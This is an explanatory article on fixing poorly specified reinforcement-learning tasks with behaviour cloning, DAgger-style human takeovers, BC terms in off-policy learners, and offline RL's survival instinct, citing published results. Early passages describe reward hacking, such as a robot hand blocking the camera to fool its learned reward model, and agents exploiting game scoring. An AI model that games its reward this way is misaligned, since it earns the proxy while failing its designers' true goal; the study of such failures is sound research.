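# Behaviour cloning and human takeover as remedies for poorly specified reinforcement-learning tasks

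## What a poorly specified task is, and the learning methods involved

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm or a car, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer's program computes after each action. The agent has no other information about what the designer wants, and it knows only what its sensors record about its surroundings. A task is poorly specified when the reward leaves out something the designer cares about, or when the state the agent observes leaves out something it needs.

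Engineers often try to fix such tasks by using human behaviour. One method is behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to reproduce recorded human actions, sometimes by adding imitation as an extra term alongside the reward. Another method lets a human supervisor take control from the agent during a run and uses these takeovers as a training signal.

### States, rewards and the actor-critic update

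At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ (the position and speed of a car, say), takes an action $a$ (a steering angle), receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks the action. The agent aims for a high return, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

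A policy's expected return depends only on how often the policy visits each state-action pair. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write the return as the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's reward times the discounted number of visits to it. These visit counts, scaled to add up to one, are the policy's occupancy measure.

Actor-critic methods, which are common in robotics, train two neural networks. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and keeps to its policy afterwards. The actor is the policy itself. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, set out the standard update, which runs as follows:

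1. The agent acts, and the program stores each transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) this is a memory of fixed size that drops its oldest entries when it is full.
2. The learner draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer.
3. For each transition it computes a target value for the critic,
$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \pi'(s')),$$
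where $Q'$ and $\pi'$ are slowly changing copies of the two networks that keep the target steady.
4. It adjusts the critic so that $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $y$.
5. It adjusts the actor so that the actor's own action in $s$ gets a higher value from the critic. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives this step as a loss to minimise, $-\mathbb{E}_s\,Q(s,\pi(s))$.

The target does not require the current policy to have chosen the action $a$. An older version of the agent or a human with a joystick may have chosen it. This makes the method off-policy, so human data can go into the same buffer as the agent's own experience.

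The critic only estimates the value of actions. Fujimoto and colleagues show that an actor trained to maximise an imprecise critic's estimates tends to end up with actions whose value the critic overestimates. Their algorithm, TD3, limits this by computing targets from the lower of two critics' estimates. Better learning methods can reduce such errors, but a poor specification would do the same harm even with a perfect critic.

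### Three gaps in a specification

The reward may be wrong. A true reward would express what the designer wants, but the designer trains the agent on a proxy reward that is easier to compute. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so the learned reward model scored the attempt as a success. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high proxy reward but a poor true reward.

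Leaving something out of the reward does not always cause this. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true 2), even though the owner prefers the latter. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no choice of whole rooms produces such a reversal. But a reversal is possible if the robot can act at random, because cleaning the attic on half of all days earns more proxy reward and less true reward than cleaning the kitchen every day.

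Formally, a true reward and a proxy are hackable if some policy has a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless both put all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. This definition is strict because a pair counts as hackable if such a reversal exists, whether or not training will run into it. On the practical risk, Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built deliberately imperfect proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

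The reward may also be sparse or absent. A robot that has to push a plug into a socket might receive 1 when the plug is in and 0 at every other moment. That reward can be correct, but the robot may receive only zeros for a very long time, which gives it nothing to learn from. Other tasks, such as driving considerately in traffic, have no reward at all because nobody has a formula for one.

Finally, the observation may lack a variable that determines what happens next or which action is right. This is called partial observability. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trained a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The policy's input consisted of the car's position, heading and speed, its distances to the lane edges, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. The input did not include a second obstacle just behind the nearest one, although the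 human driver who supplied the training data could see it.

More optimisation closes none of these gaps. With a wrong reward it can make matters worse: Skalse and colleagues describe runs in which the true and proxy rewards climb together at first, after which the true reward collapses while the proxy goes on rising. With no reward there is nothing to optimise. With a missing variable, two situations that call for different actions can produce the same input, so the policy has to treat them alike, and training finds at best the least bad compromise. (A policy with memory can sometimes recover the variable from earlier observations, but only if they contain some trace of it.)

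Extra updates do not help with a sparse reward either, as long as the buffer holds no success. Suppose a task needs 20 correct yes-or-no choices in a row. Random attempts succeed about once in a million, and until one does, every stored reward is zero and the actor gets no signal about how to improve. Unlike in other poorly specified tasks, the optimum here is already the right behaviour, and the only difficulty is finding it. Human guidance can solve this search problem, because a single demonstration puts a success into the buffer, from which the critic can pass value back step by step to earlier states. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) reports a related effect in simulated drones and standard control tasks, where agents learned faster from a reward signal derived from human interaction than from handcrafted or binary rewards.

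### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning applied to actions. Given a set of recorded state-action pairs, the learner picks the policy with the lowest total loss over them. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the usual choice of loss, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is small when the policy assigns high probability to the action that the human took. No reward appears anywhere in this. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, name two reasons for the method's popularity: in many domains people find it easier to demonstrate a behaviour than to write a reward for it, and imitation removes the need for exploration. (Added to the actor's objective in step 5 above, the same loss becomes a behaviour-cloning term.)

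The weakness of cloning on its own is compounding error. If a cloned driving policy drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the recordings contain no example of steering back, because the human who supplied the data never drifted. The new state lies outside the data support, the set of state-action pairs that occur in the data. The policy's next action is therefore closer to a guess, so the error is likely to be larger and the car moves further from anything in the recordings.

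Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states the expert visits, its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. One factor of $T$ arises because the first mistake can happen at any step, and the other because every later step may then go wrong too. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per run on the expert's states, but could average up to ten on the states it reaches itself.

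They also cloned a human player's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, and extra laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player often got stuck right up against one, a position the data did not cover.

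Foster and colleagues later showed that the learner's shortfall relative to the expert need only grow linearly with the length of the task if the expert is deterministic, training uses the logarithmic loss above, and one policy is shared across all time steps. They also showed that no interactive method can do better without further assumptions. Their main analysis assumes that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy. That assumption fails if the expert acts on a variable missing from the learner's observations, so the result is least reassuring for the third gap.

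In the worst case, errors grow faster when actions are continuous, as with steering angles or joint torques. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The result covers any method that learns from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning. It is consistent with the linear bound, which relies on matching the expert in a sense that Simchowitz and colleagues show is unattainable for deterministic policies with continuous actions. Exponential growth does not occur in every case. Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions and found that its performance relative to the expert did not depend on the length of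 the task. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids this exponential growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path.

### DAgger, and what a takeover contains

The classic answer to compounding error is to collect human actions in the states the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues do this with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first clones the expert's runs. It then runs its own policy, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action they would have taken. The learner adds these labels to the old data, retrains on everything, and repeats the process. In the kart game, each round added one lap, about 1,000 data points, and after 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track.

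DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now measures errors on the learner's own states and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra loss grows only linearly with $T$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, and the bound is then quadratic again.

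Recent work casts some doubt on whether all this interaction is necessary. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that two simpler measures prevent exponential error. If the system is stable without feedback, having the policy commit to short sequences of actions is enough. In other systems, adding random noise to some of the expert's actions during the demonstrations helps, because the recordings then include corrections. On a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, sufficiently strong noise did about as well as the iterative methods. However, the theory assumes that the learner and expert observe the same complete state, so it doesn't establish whether noise would be enough when a variable is missing.

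DAgger also works poorly with human experts. Kelly and colleagues point out that people steer by feeling how the car responds, but the car doesn't respond to a person who labels actions while the learner drives. One variant of DAgger switches control between the human and the learner at random from one step to the next, but this makes the steering seem to lag, and drivers start to overcorrect. Their alternative, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), lets the learner drive until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The human then takes uninterrupted control, brings the car back to safety, and returns control to the learner. HG-DAgger adds only the human's actions during these recoveries to the training data.

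Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car with simulated obstacles. All policies started from 10,000 cloned action labels and went through further rounds of training. In roughly a kilometre of driving, the purely cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The test used only five obstacle layouts, so the evidence is limited, and Kelly and colleagues treat it as a reason for further testing. They note that the method does not suit tasks in which a human cannot spot danger and react quickly.

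A takeover of this kind provides two pieces of information. Its timing shows that the human judged the agent's behaviour to be unacceptable or about to become so, and the corrective action serves as a small demonstration. HG-DAgger trains the policy only on the corrective actions and uses the timing separately, to set a threshold for a risk estimate. Luo and colleagues explain that the timing can be useful even when the correction is a poor example to copy. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a crash, an agent that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. Luo and colleagues' own algorithm learns from the timing and does not need the corrections to be good.

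Two questions therefore apply to every method that relies on human guidance: what missing information the guidance supplies, and what the agent does in states where the human gave none. A demonstration can show the agent how to reach a rare reward and reflect preferences that the designer never wrote into the reward, but it does not let a car detect what its sensors miss. In HG-DAgger, the states without guidance are all those in which the supervisor did not take the wheel, perhaps because the driving was good or because the danger was not yet visible.

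## How a behaviour-cloning term works inside an off-policy learner

Human data can enter an off-policy learner through the replay buffer or through a behaviour-cloning (BC) term in the actor's objective. Most algorithms use both, so the two are easy to confuse. From the recorded transitions, the critic learns how much reward followed the human's actions, but nothing about what the reward leaves out. The BC term doesn't depend on the reward, so it can make up for what the reward leaves out.

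### The TD3+BC objective

The simplest version is TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021) introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They designed it for offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of recorded transitions $D$ and cannot try anything out. TD3+BC keeps TD3's critic update and changes the actor's objective to

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right].$$

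The first part is the usual actor objective, and the second subtracts the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded one. Setting the derivative to zero shows where the two balance:

$$\pi(s) = a + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\nabla_a Q(s,\pi(s)).$$

The actor starts from the human's action and moves in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises, going further where the rise is steeper. If the estimate is flat around the human's action, the actor copies that action. If the data contain several actions for the same state, their average takes the place of $a$, and this average can be a bad action. For example, if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action steers into the obstacle.

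The weight $\lambda$ needs some care. Fujimoto and Gu point out that with actions between −1 and 1 the squared distance is at most 4, whereas Q-values can be as large as the rewards make them. They therefore set

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|},$$

with $\alpha = 2.5$, computing the average over the current batch and treating it as a constant. Multiplying every reward by ten then leaves the balance unchanged. Other harmless changes to the reward can still upset it. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward doesn't alter which policy is best, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it raises every Q-value by 100. If the values were positive to begin with, $\lambda$ falls and the actor imitates more.

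Sources differ on where they put the weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, keeps it on the critic term, so a larger weight means less imitation. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) puts it on the squared distance, so a larger weight means more imitation. From here on, $w$ is the weight on the BC term, equivalent to $1/\lambda$ in the formula above.

### Three reasons the term can help

A BC term can help the agent find reward early. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using up to 100 demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality. In the three-block task, the reward changed only when every block was in place. Their method succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for cloning alone and 0 per cent for reinforcement learning without demonstrations.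 When they removed the BC term but left the demonstrations in the replay buffer, learning the three-block task took about twice as long. With four blocks and some reward for each block placed, the arm trained without the BC term learned to add one block and then stopped, because continuing risked the blocks already in position. With the BC term, it got past this point, although the four-block test used only two random seeds.

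The BC term can also keep the critic away from actions it has no data on. The critic has to extrapolate the value of such actions. When it overestimates one, the actor moves toward that action and the overestimate enters the critic's targets, which spreads the error to earlier states. *Know Your Boundaries* (Goo and Niekum, 2022) describes this as a vicious cycle that can make training diverge. An online agent would try the overrated action, get less reward than expected and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. A BC term interrupts the cycle by keeping the actor close to recorded actions.

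Fujimoto and Gu's results fit this explanation. On 15 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, TD3+BC reached a total normalised score of 979, against 595 for cloning alone. CQL, an offline method that lowers the critic's estimates for actions missing from the data, reached 764. Without the BC term, TD3 performed well only on some of the datasets generated by random policies.

Finally, the term can supply preferences that the reward omits. Human drivers brake gently, stay in their lane and keep up with traffic. An actor penalised for departing from their recorded actions will tend to do the same, even if the reward covers none of these behaviours.

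Only this last effect repairs a wrong specification. With unlimited experience and a perfect critic, the agent would need no help with the other two problems, but a reward that ignores comfort would still produce uncomfortable driving. Many published gains from BC terms are therefore weak evidence that these terms help when the reward is wrong. Nair and colleagues, like Fujimoto and Gu, tested their policies on the task the reward described, so their results can't show whether imitation added anything the reward lacked.

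### Choosing the weight

A small example shows how the BC term can correct a wrong reward, and why it is hard to set its weight. Suppose a car has to choose a single speed $v$. The proxy reward is highest at 30 m/s, the human drove at 20 m/s, and the true reward would be highest at 22 m/s, since the human was a little too cautious. If both losses are quadratic, the learner minimises

$$(v-30)^2 + w\,(v-20)^2,$$

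and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v = \frac{30 + 20w}{1+w}.$$

The result is a weighted average of the two speeds. The table gives the squared error when the true optimum is 22 m/s and when it is 27 m/s, in which case the human was much too slow.

| BC weight $w$ | Speed chosen (m/s) | Squared error if 22 is right | Squared error if 27 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (proxy only) | 30 | 64 | 9 |
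| 1 | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 22 | 0 | 25 |
| Pure imitation | 20 | 4 | 49 |

If the true optimum is 22 m/s, the mixture beats pure imitation only when $w$ exceeds 1.5, and it matches the optimum exactly at $w = 4$. If the true optimum is 27 m/s, a weight of 4 does worse than ignoring the human, and the best weight is about 0.43. The learner has the same proxy and the same recordings in both cases, so it cannot work out the right weight from its data. That weight depends on the true reward, which is unknown. There may also be no weight that gives the true optimum. If the optimum were 18 m/s, no mixture would do better than pure imitation, and if it were 32 m/s, the proxy alone would be best.

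The usual way of tuning $w$ doesn't solve this problem. Researchers try several values and keep the one with the highest score. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) describes a search over values from 1 to 1,000, followed by a finer one for each environment, and reports that the best value varied significantly between tasks. Such a search requires a score that measures what the designer wants. A designer who had only the proxy would choose $w = 0$ and get a car that drives at 30 m/s. Fujimoto and Gu's normalisation makes weights roughly comparable across tasks, but it doesn't determine how far the designer should trust the human.

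The human's actions can also be the only source of error. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested TD3+BC with an exact critic. The best action was the point (0, 0), but the 10,000 recorded actions were scattered around (2, 2), so imitation could only do harm. TD3+BC did not reach the best action because the BC term pulled the policy towards the recordings.

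### Margins, filters, schedules and KL penalties

Most variants of the BC term are designed to stop mediocre demonstrations from holding the agent back. This is useful when the reward is right, but it can also remove the human influence that would have corrected a wrong reward.

In games with a small set of possible actions, the learner often has no separate actor and simply takes the action with the highest Q-value, so imitation has to work through the critic. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, do this with a margin loss. Their algorithm, DQfD, adds the following term for each state in the human data:

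$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the human's action, and the margin $l$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss reaches zero only when the critic values the human's action at least 0.8 above all the others. If the critic gives the human's action a value of 5.0 and another action 5.5, the loss is 5.5 + 0.8 − 5.0 = 1.3, and training raises the first value relative to the second until it is higher by 0.8. Hester and colleagues added the term because a demonstration covers only one action in each state. Without it, the critic's estimates for the untried actions would be arbitrary, and its updates would propagate the highest of them. With the term, the Q-values are no longer pure estimates of return.

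They tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, with between three and twelve human-played episodes per game. During the first million steps it outscored a similar learner without demonstrations in 41 games, and it eventually beat the best human episode in 14. Pure imitation did worse than the human in every game. This is mostly evidence of faster learning, but two of the games also bear on wrong rewards:

- In Private Eye, standard agents learned from rewards clipped to 1, so 25,000 points counted no more than 10. Hester and colleagues replaced the clipping with a logarithmic scale for all the learners they trained. In other words, they corrected the reward itself instead of relying on demonstrations to make up for it.
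- In Road Runner, agents typically find a way of exploiting the scoring that is very different from human play. DQfD's demonstrations contained only human play, with a best score of 20,200, but it went on to beat that score and ended level with the learner that had no demonstrations. This suggests that the margin loss did not hold it to the human's level of play. One possible reason is that the loss applies only in states the human visited.

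Nair and colleagues use a filter instead. They apply the BC term to a demonstrated action only if the critic currently rates it above the actor's own:

$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \|\pi(s_i)-a_i\|^2\;\mathbb{1}\left[Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so imitation stops wherever the critic rates the agent's action above the demonstrated one. The filter sped up learning in the three-block task but had mixed results on longer tasks. *SCAPE* (2021) notes that switching the loss on and off tends to produce oscillating gradients. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), the filter did worse than a smoothly decreasing weight, possibly because the critic misjudges actions early in training.

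A wrong reward causes a more basic problem for the filter, because its critic has learned from the proxy. In the speed example, the critic assigns a higher value to every speed between 20 and 40 m/s than to the human's 20 m/s. As soon as the car drives faster than the human, the filter switches imitation off, and the car ends up at 30 m/s whatever the value of $w$.

Reducing the weight to zero over time has the same result. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains robot policies that take images and language as input, holds the weight constant for the first 100,000 training steps, lowers it linearly to zero over the next 200,000, and keeps it there. (The learner is on-policy, meaning that it updates only from fresh experience, but the schedule would work the same way off-policy.) This makes sense if the demonstrations are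 meant to get learning started, but if they are meant to correct the reward, the schedule removes the correction before training ends, and given enough further training the car speeds up to 30 m/s.

The last variant replaces the squared distance with a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over actions departs from the human's distribution $\beta(a \mid s)$. Goo and Niekum prove that penalising this divergence is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the Q-values. When the reference is the human's own distribution, the penalty is $-\log \beta(a \mid s)$, which is small for common actions, large for rare ones and infinite for actions the human never takes. With a weight $w$ on the divergence, the best policy for a given critic is

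$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(Q(s,a)/w\right).$$

This form accounts for the human's consistency. If the human's speeds in the example follow a normal distribution around 20 m/s with variance $\sigma^2$, the learner's average speed follows the earlier formula with $w/2\sigma^2$ in place of $w$. A steady driver therefore influences the learner more than an erratic one with the same average speed, whereas with the squared distance the two have the same influence.

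*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) connects the KL form to another common method with the same underlying objective, in which the learner clones the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high Q-values. In practice, adding a BC loss to a critic loss was very sensitive to the weight and to the size of the critic's values. Cloning the recorded actions with normalised, capped weights was more stable.

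Goo and Niekum object that a strong KL penalty makes the policy settle on whatever the human did most often, which reduces training to plain cloning. They prefer a penalty that is zero for every action above some minimum probability in the data and infinite for the rest, so that the policy can still choose a rare but excellent action. This is sensible when the critic correctly identifies the excellent actions. But when the reward is wrong, an action's frequency is useful evidence of what people want. If one driver in a hundred goes at 30 m/s and the minimum probability is below 1%, this penalty allows the car to drive at that speed all the time.

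### Combined losses in practice

In *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019) measured what the BC term contributes to a complete system. Their method, Cycle-of-Learning, first trains the actor and critic on human demonstrations, with a loss that combines the BC term, the usual actor and critic losses and a penalty on large network weights. It keeps the same loss while the agent practises, and draws 25 per cent of each batch from the human data. The main test was a simulated lunar lander, which received a reward at every step in the dense version and the accumulated reward only at the end of the episode in the sparse version.

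With dense reward, the full method averaged 262 over training. Without the BC term it averaged −106, even though every batch still contained demonstrations. That version did well for the first few hundred thousand steps, then deteriorated and collapsed suddenly several times. Cloning first and then switching to ordinary reinforcement learning averaged −57, while reinforcement learning with no demonstrations averaged 153. So in this test, using human data without a lasting BC term was worse than using no human data. The evidence is limited, because Goecks and colleagues used three random seeds and the standard error for the version without the BC term was 197.

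The Cycle-of-Learning loss ablations cover only the dense reward. The sparse-reward experiments compare the full method with other algorithms. In these, reinforcement learning without demonstrations made effectively no progress, while Cycle-of-Learning learned about as well as it had with dense reward. This comparison shows the value of the full method but does not isolate the BC term. The dense and sparse versions also reward the same behaviour and differ only in when the reward arrives, so neither tests whether imitation can correct a wrong reward.

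A driving experiment comes closer. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, gave their agent a deliberately incomplete reward. It contained a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle and one for coming within a metre of the road's edge or leaving the road. It contained nothing about making progress, driving smoothly or obeying traffic rules, which the agent was supposed to pick up from recordings of human driving. Their method, BC-SAC, adds a BC term to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also gives the actor a bonus for keeping its choices varied:

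$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log\pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

$\mathcal{H}$ measures how varied the choices are, and $\lambda$ is now the weight on imitation. The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model predicted which segments were likely to lead to a collision or near miss, and all the methods did best when trained on the most difficult tenth. The results below come from that setting. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and MGAIL is an imitation method that trains in the simulator but uses no reward.

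| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The last column is the best evidence that imitation supplied something the reward had left out. With only the safety reward, the car covered 71 per cent of the human's distance, and adding the BC term raised this to 88 per cent. Failures also fell compared with SAC, but the reward already penalised the behaviour that leads to them, so a perfect optimiser would not have needed imitation to avoid them. Here the BC term probably helped SAC to learn what its reward already contained.

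The repair was also incomplete. BC-SAC covered less distance than either imitation method, and over all segments it failed slightly more often than MGAIL. In a sample of failures that Lu and colleagues examined, seven of BC-SAC's and none of MGAIL's involved straying into another lane or merging badly. The amount of human data also seems to matter. When trained on only the hardest 1 per cent of segments, BC-SAC covered no more distance than SAC, although its results varied widely between seeds. Adding a small explicit reward for progress increased the distance considerably without much loss of safety. When the designer can write a preference down, rewarding it explicitly may be better than leaving it to imitation.

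Lu and colleagues found that balancing the two objectives worked best, but they had to choose the ratio by rule of thumb. They ran one imitation update for every eight reinforcement-learning updates.

How to weight the BC term remains an open problem after Cycle-of-Learning and BC-SAC. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares BC weights of 1 and 10, both fixed and falling to zero, for agents that learn first from recordings and then from their own experience. Among the falling weights, starting at 10 made training much more stable than starting at 1 in a simulated kitchen and in a task where a robot hand turns a pen. In a large maze that a four-legged robot had to cross, starting at 10 made both stability and final performance worse. In one version of the pen task, a fixed weight of 10 was more stable than ANCHOR's own method, which penalises KL divergence, but its final success rate was lower. The methods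 also differed in their replay data and critic settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty's form. Even in these tests, which measure how well agents keep and improve a skill under the task's own reward, the best weight changes from one task to the next.

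## Why competent demonstrations can make up for a wrong reward

A BC term corrects a wrong reward only if its weight is suitable, and choosing that weight requires knowing the true reward. But recorded data can sometimes lead an agent to good behaviour even when the reward contains no information about the task. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline agents on recorded runs after replacing every reward with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. Many of these agents did well on the true task, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

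One of the tasks was the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. Its true reward gives 1 point for every step the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negated reward therefore penalises the robot for staying upright and moving forward. In one set of recordings, the robot fell after 457 steps on average. An agent trained on the same recordings with the negated reward stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000.

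### The lava-and-key grid

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. The reward is 1 for touching the key and -1 for touching the lava. The recorded runs are of poor quality and don't cover the whole grid. Runs that touched the lava stopped there, while all others continued to the end of the episode. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Cloning these runs fails because the policy also copies steps towards the lava.

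With each of the three wrong rewards, PEVI learned the same policy from the same data, and that policy reaches the key. PEVI is an offline algorithm for problems small enough to store the value of every state in a table. It is pessimistic about state-action pairs with little data. It starts from very low values and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. An action recorded four times gets five times the penalty of one recorded 100 times.

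As a simplified example, suppose the agent plans 100 steps ahead and counts −1 for every step after a recording ends. The reward is negated, so lava gives 1 and the key gives −1.

- A run that hits the lava after 5 steps totals 1 − 95 = −94.
- A run that wanders around until the recording ends at step 20 totals −80.
- A run that reaches the key totals −1, because the agent can stay there for the remaining steps.

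The wrong reward changes each total by only 1, while the missing data change it by up to 95. The agent therefore goes to the key, the only place where its data do not run out.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) relies on the same property of PEVI. Because the learned policy stays within the data support, the paper's bound on offline learning error depends on the recorded transitions, not on which of them have reward labels.

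### The two conditions

For a wrong reward to do little harm, the algorithm must be pessimistic enough to keep the agent within the data support for the whole run, not just for the next step. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\tilde r(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d^{\pi}(s,a)=0\ \text{ outside the data support},$$

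where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data and $d^{\pi}$ is the policy's occupancy measure. The reward still matters, but it only decides between policies that never leave the data.

Staying within the data must also be nearly the same as doing well. Li and colleagues call this positive data bias. They consider every wrong reward in some class and every policy that nearly solves the problem above for that reward. If the worst of these policies has a true return within about $\epsilon$ of the best possible, the data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased. When both conditions hold and the data include everything the optimal policy would do, the learned policy is close to optimal under the true reward.

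The speed example from the previous section shows how confining an agent to the recorded speeds differs from adding a BC term. The proxy was highest at 30 m/s and the true reward at 22 m/s. If the recorded speeds range from 19 to 23 m/s, the agent picks 23 m/s. Its squared error is 1, and nobody had to weigh imitation against reward. If the recorded speeds range from 19 to 28 m/s, the agent picks 28 m/s and the squared error is 36.

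Data from an optimal policy have this bias because an agent can stay within the data only by following that policy. Data from a poor policy can also have it if longer runs tend to be better, as in the grid. Li and colleagues point out that this often happens when someone steps in to prevent failures during data collection. But a skilled demonstrator who occasionally does something very bad can produce data without the bias. A cloned policy would repeat the bad action only rarely, while an agent trained with a wrong reward might choose it every time.

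### How often the effect appears

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. The table shows how ATAC, one of the algorithms their proofs cover, performed on simulated robots. An expert scores around 100. The "medium" data come from a half-trained policy, the "replay" data from many versions of a policy as it learned, and the "medium-expert" data from a half-trained policy and an expert.

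| Data | Recorded runs | Cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

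The effect is strongest on the medium hopper data, where a run's score is almost proportional to its length. It is weak for HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a run's length doesn't indicate its quality. Agents with a wrong reward did about as well as cloning on the medium HalfCheetah data, but much worse on the medium-expert data.

Broader data made the wrong reward more harmful. Switching from the medium to the replay hopper data raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 84.8 to 101.5 but lowered its score with the negated reward from 91.5 to 48.1. The replay data contain more ways of staying upright, including poor ones, so the learned behaviour depends more on the reward. The replay runs were also worse on average, which may account for part of the drop. For HalfCheetah, adding expert runs raised the score with the true reward from 51.2 to 91.5 and left the score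 with the negated reward at about 41. More varied data are therefore useful when the designer trusts the reward but can be a disadvantage otherwise.

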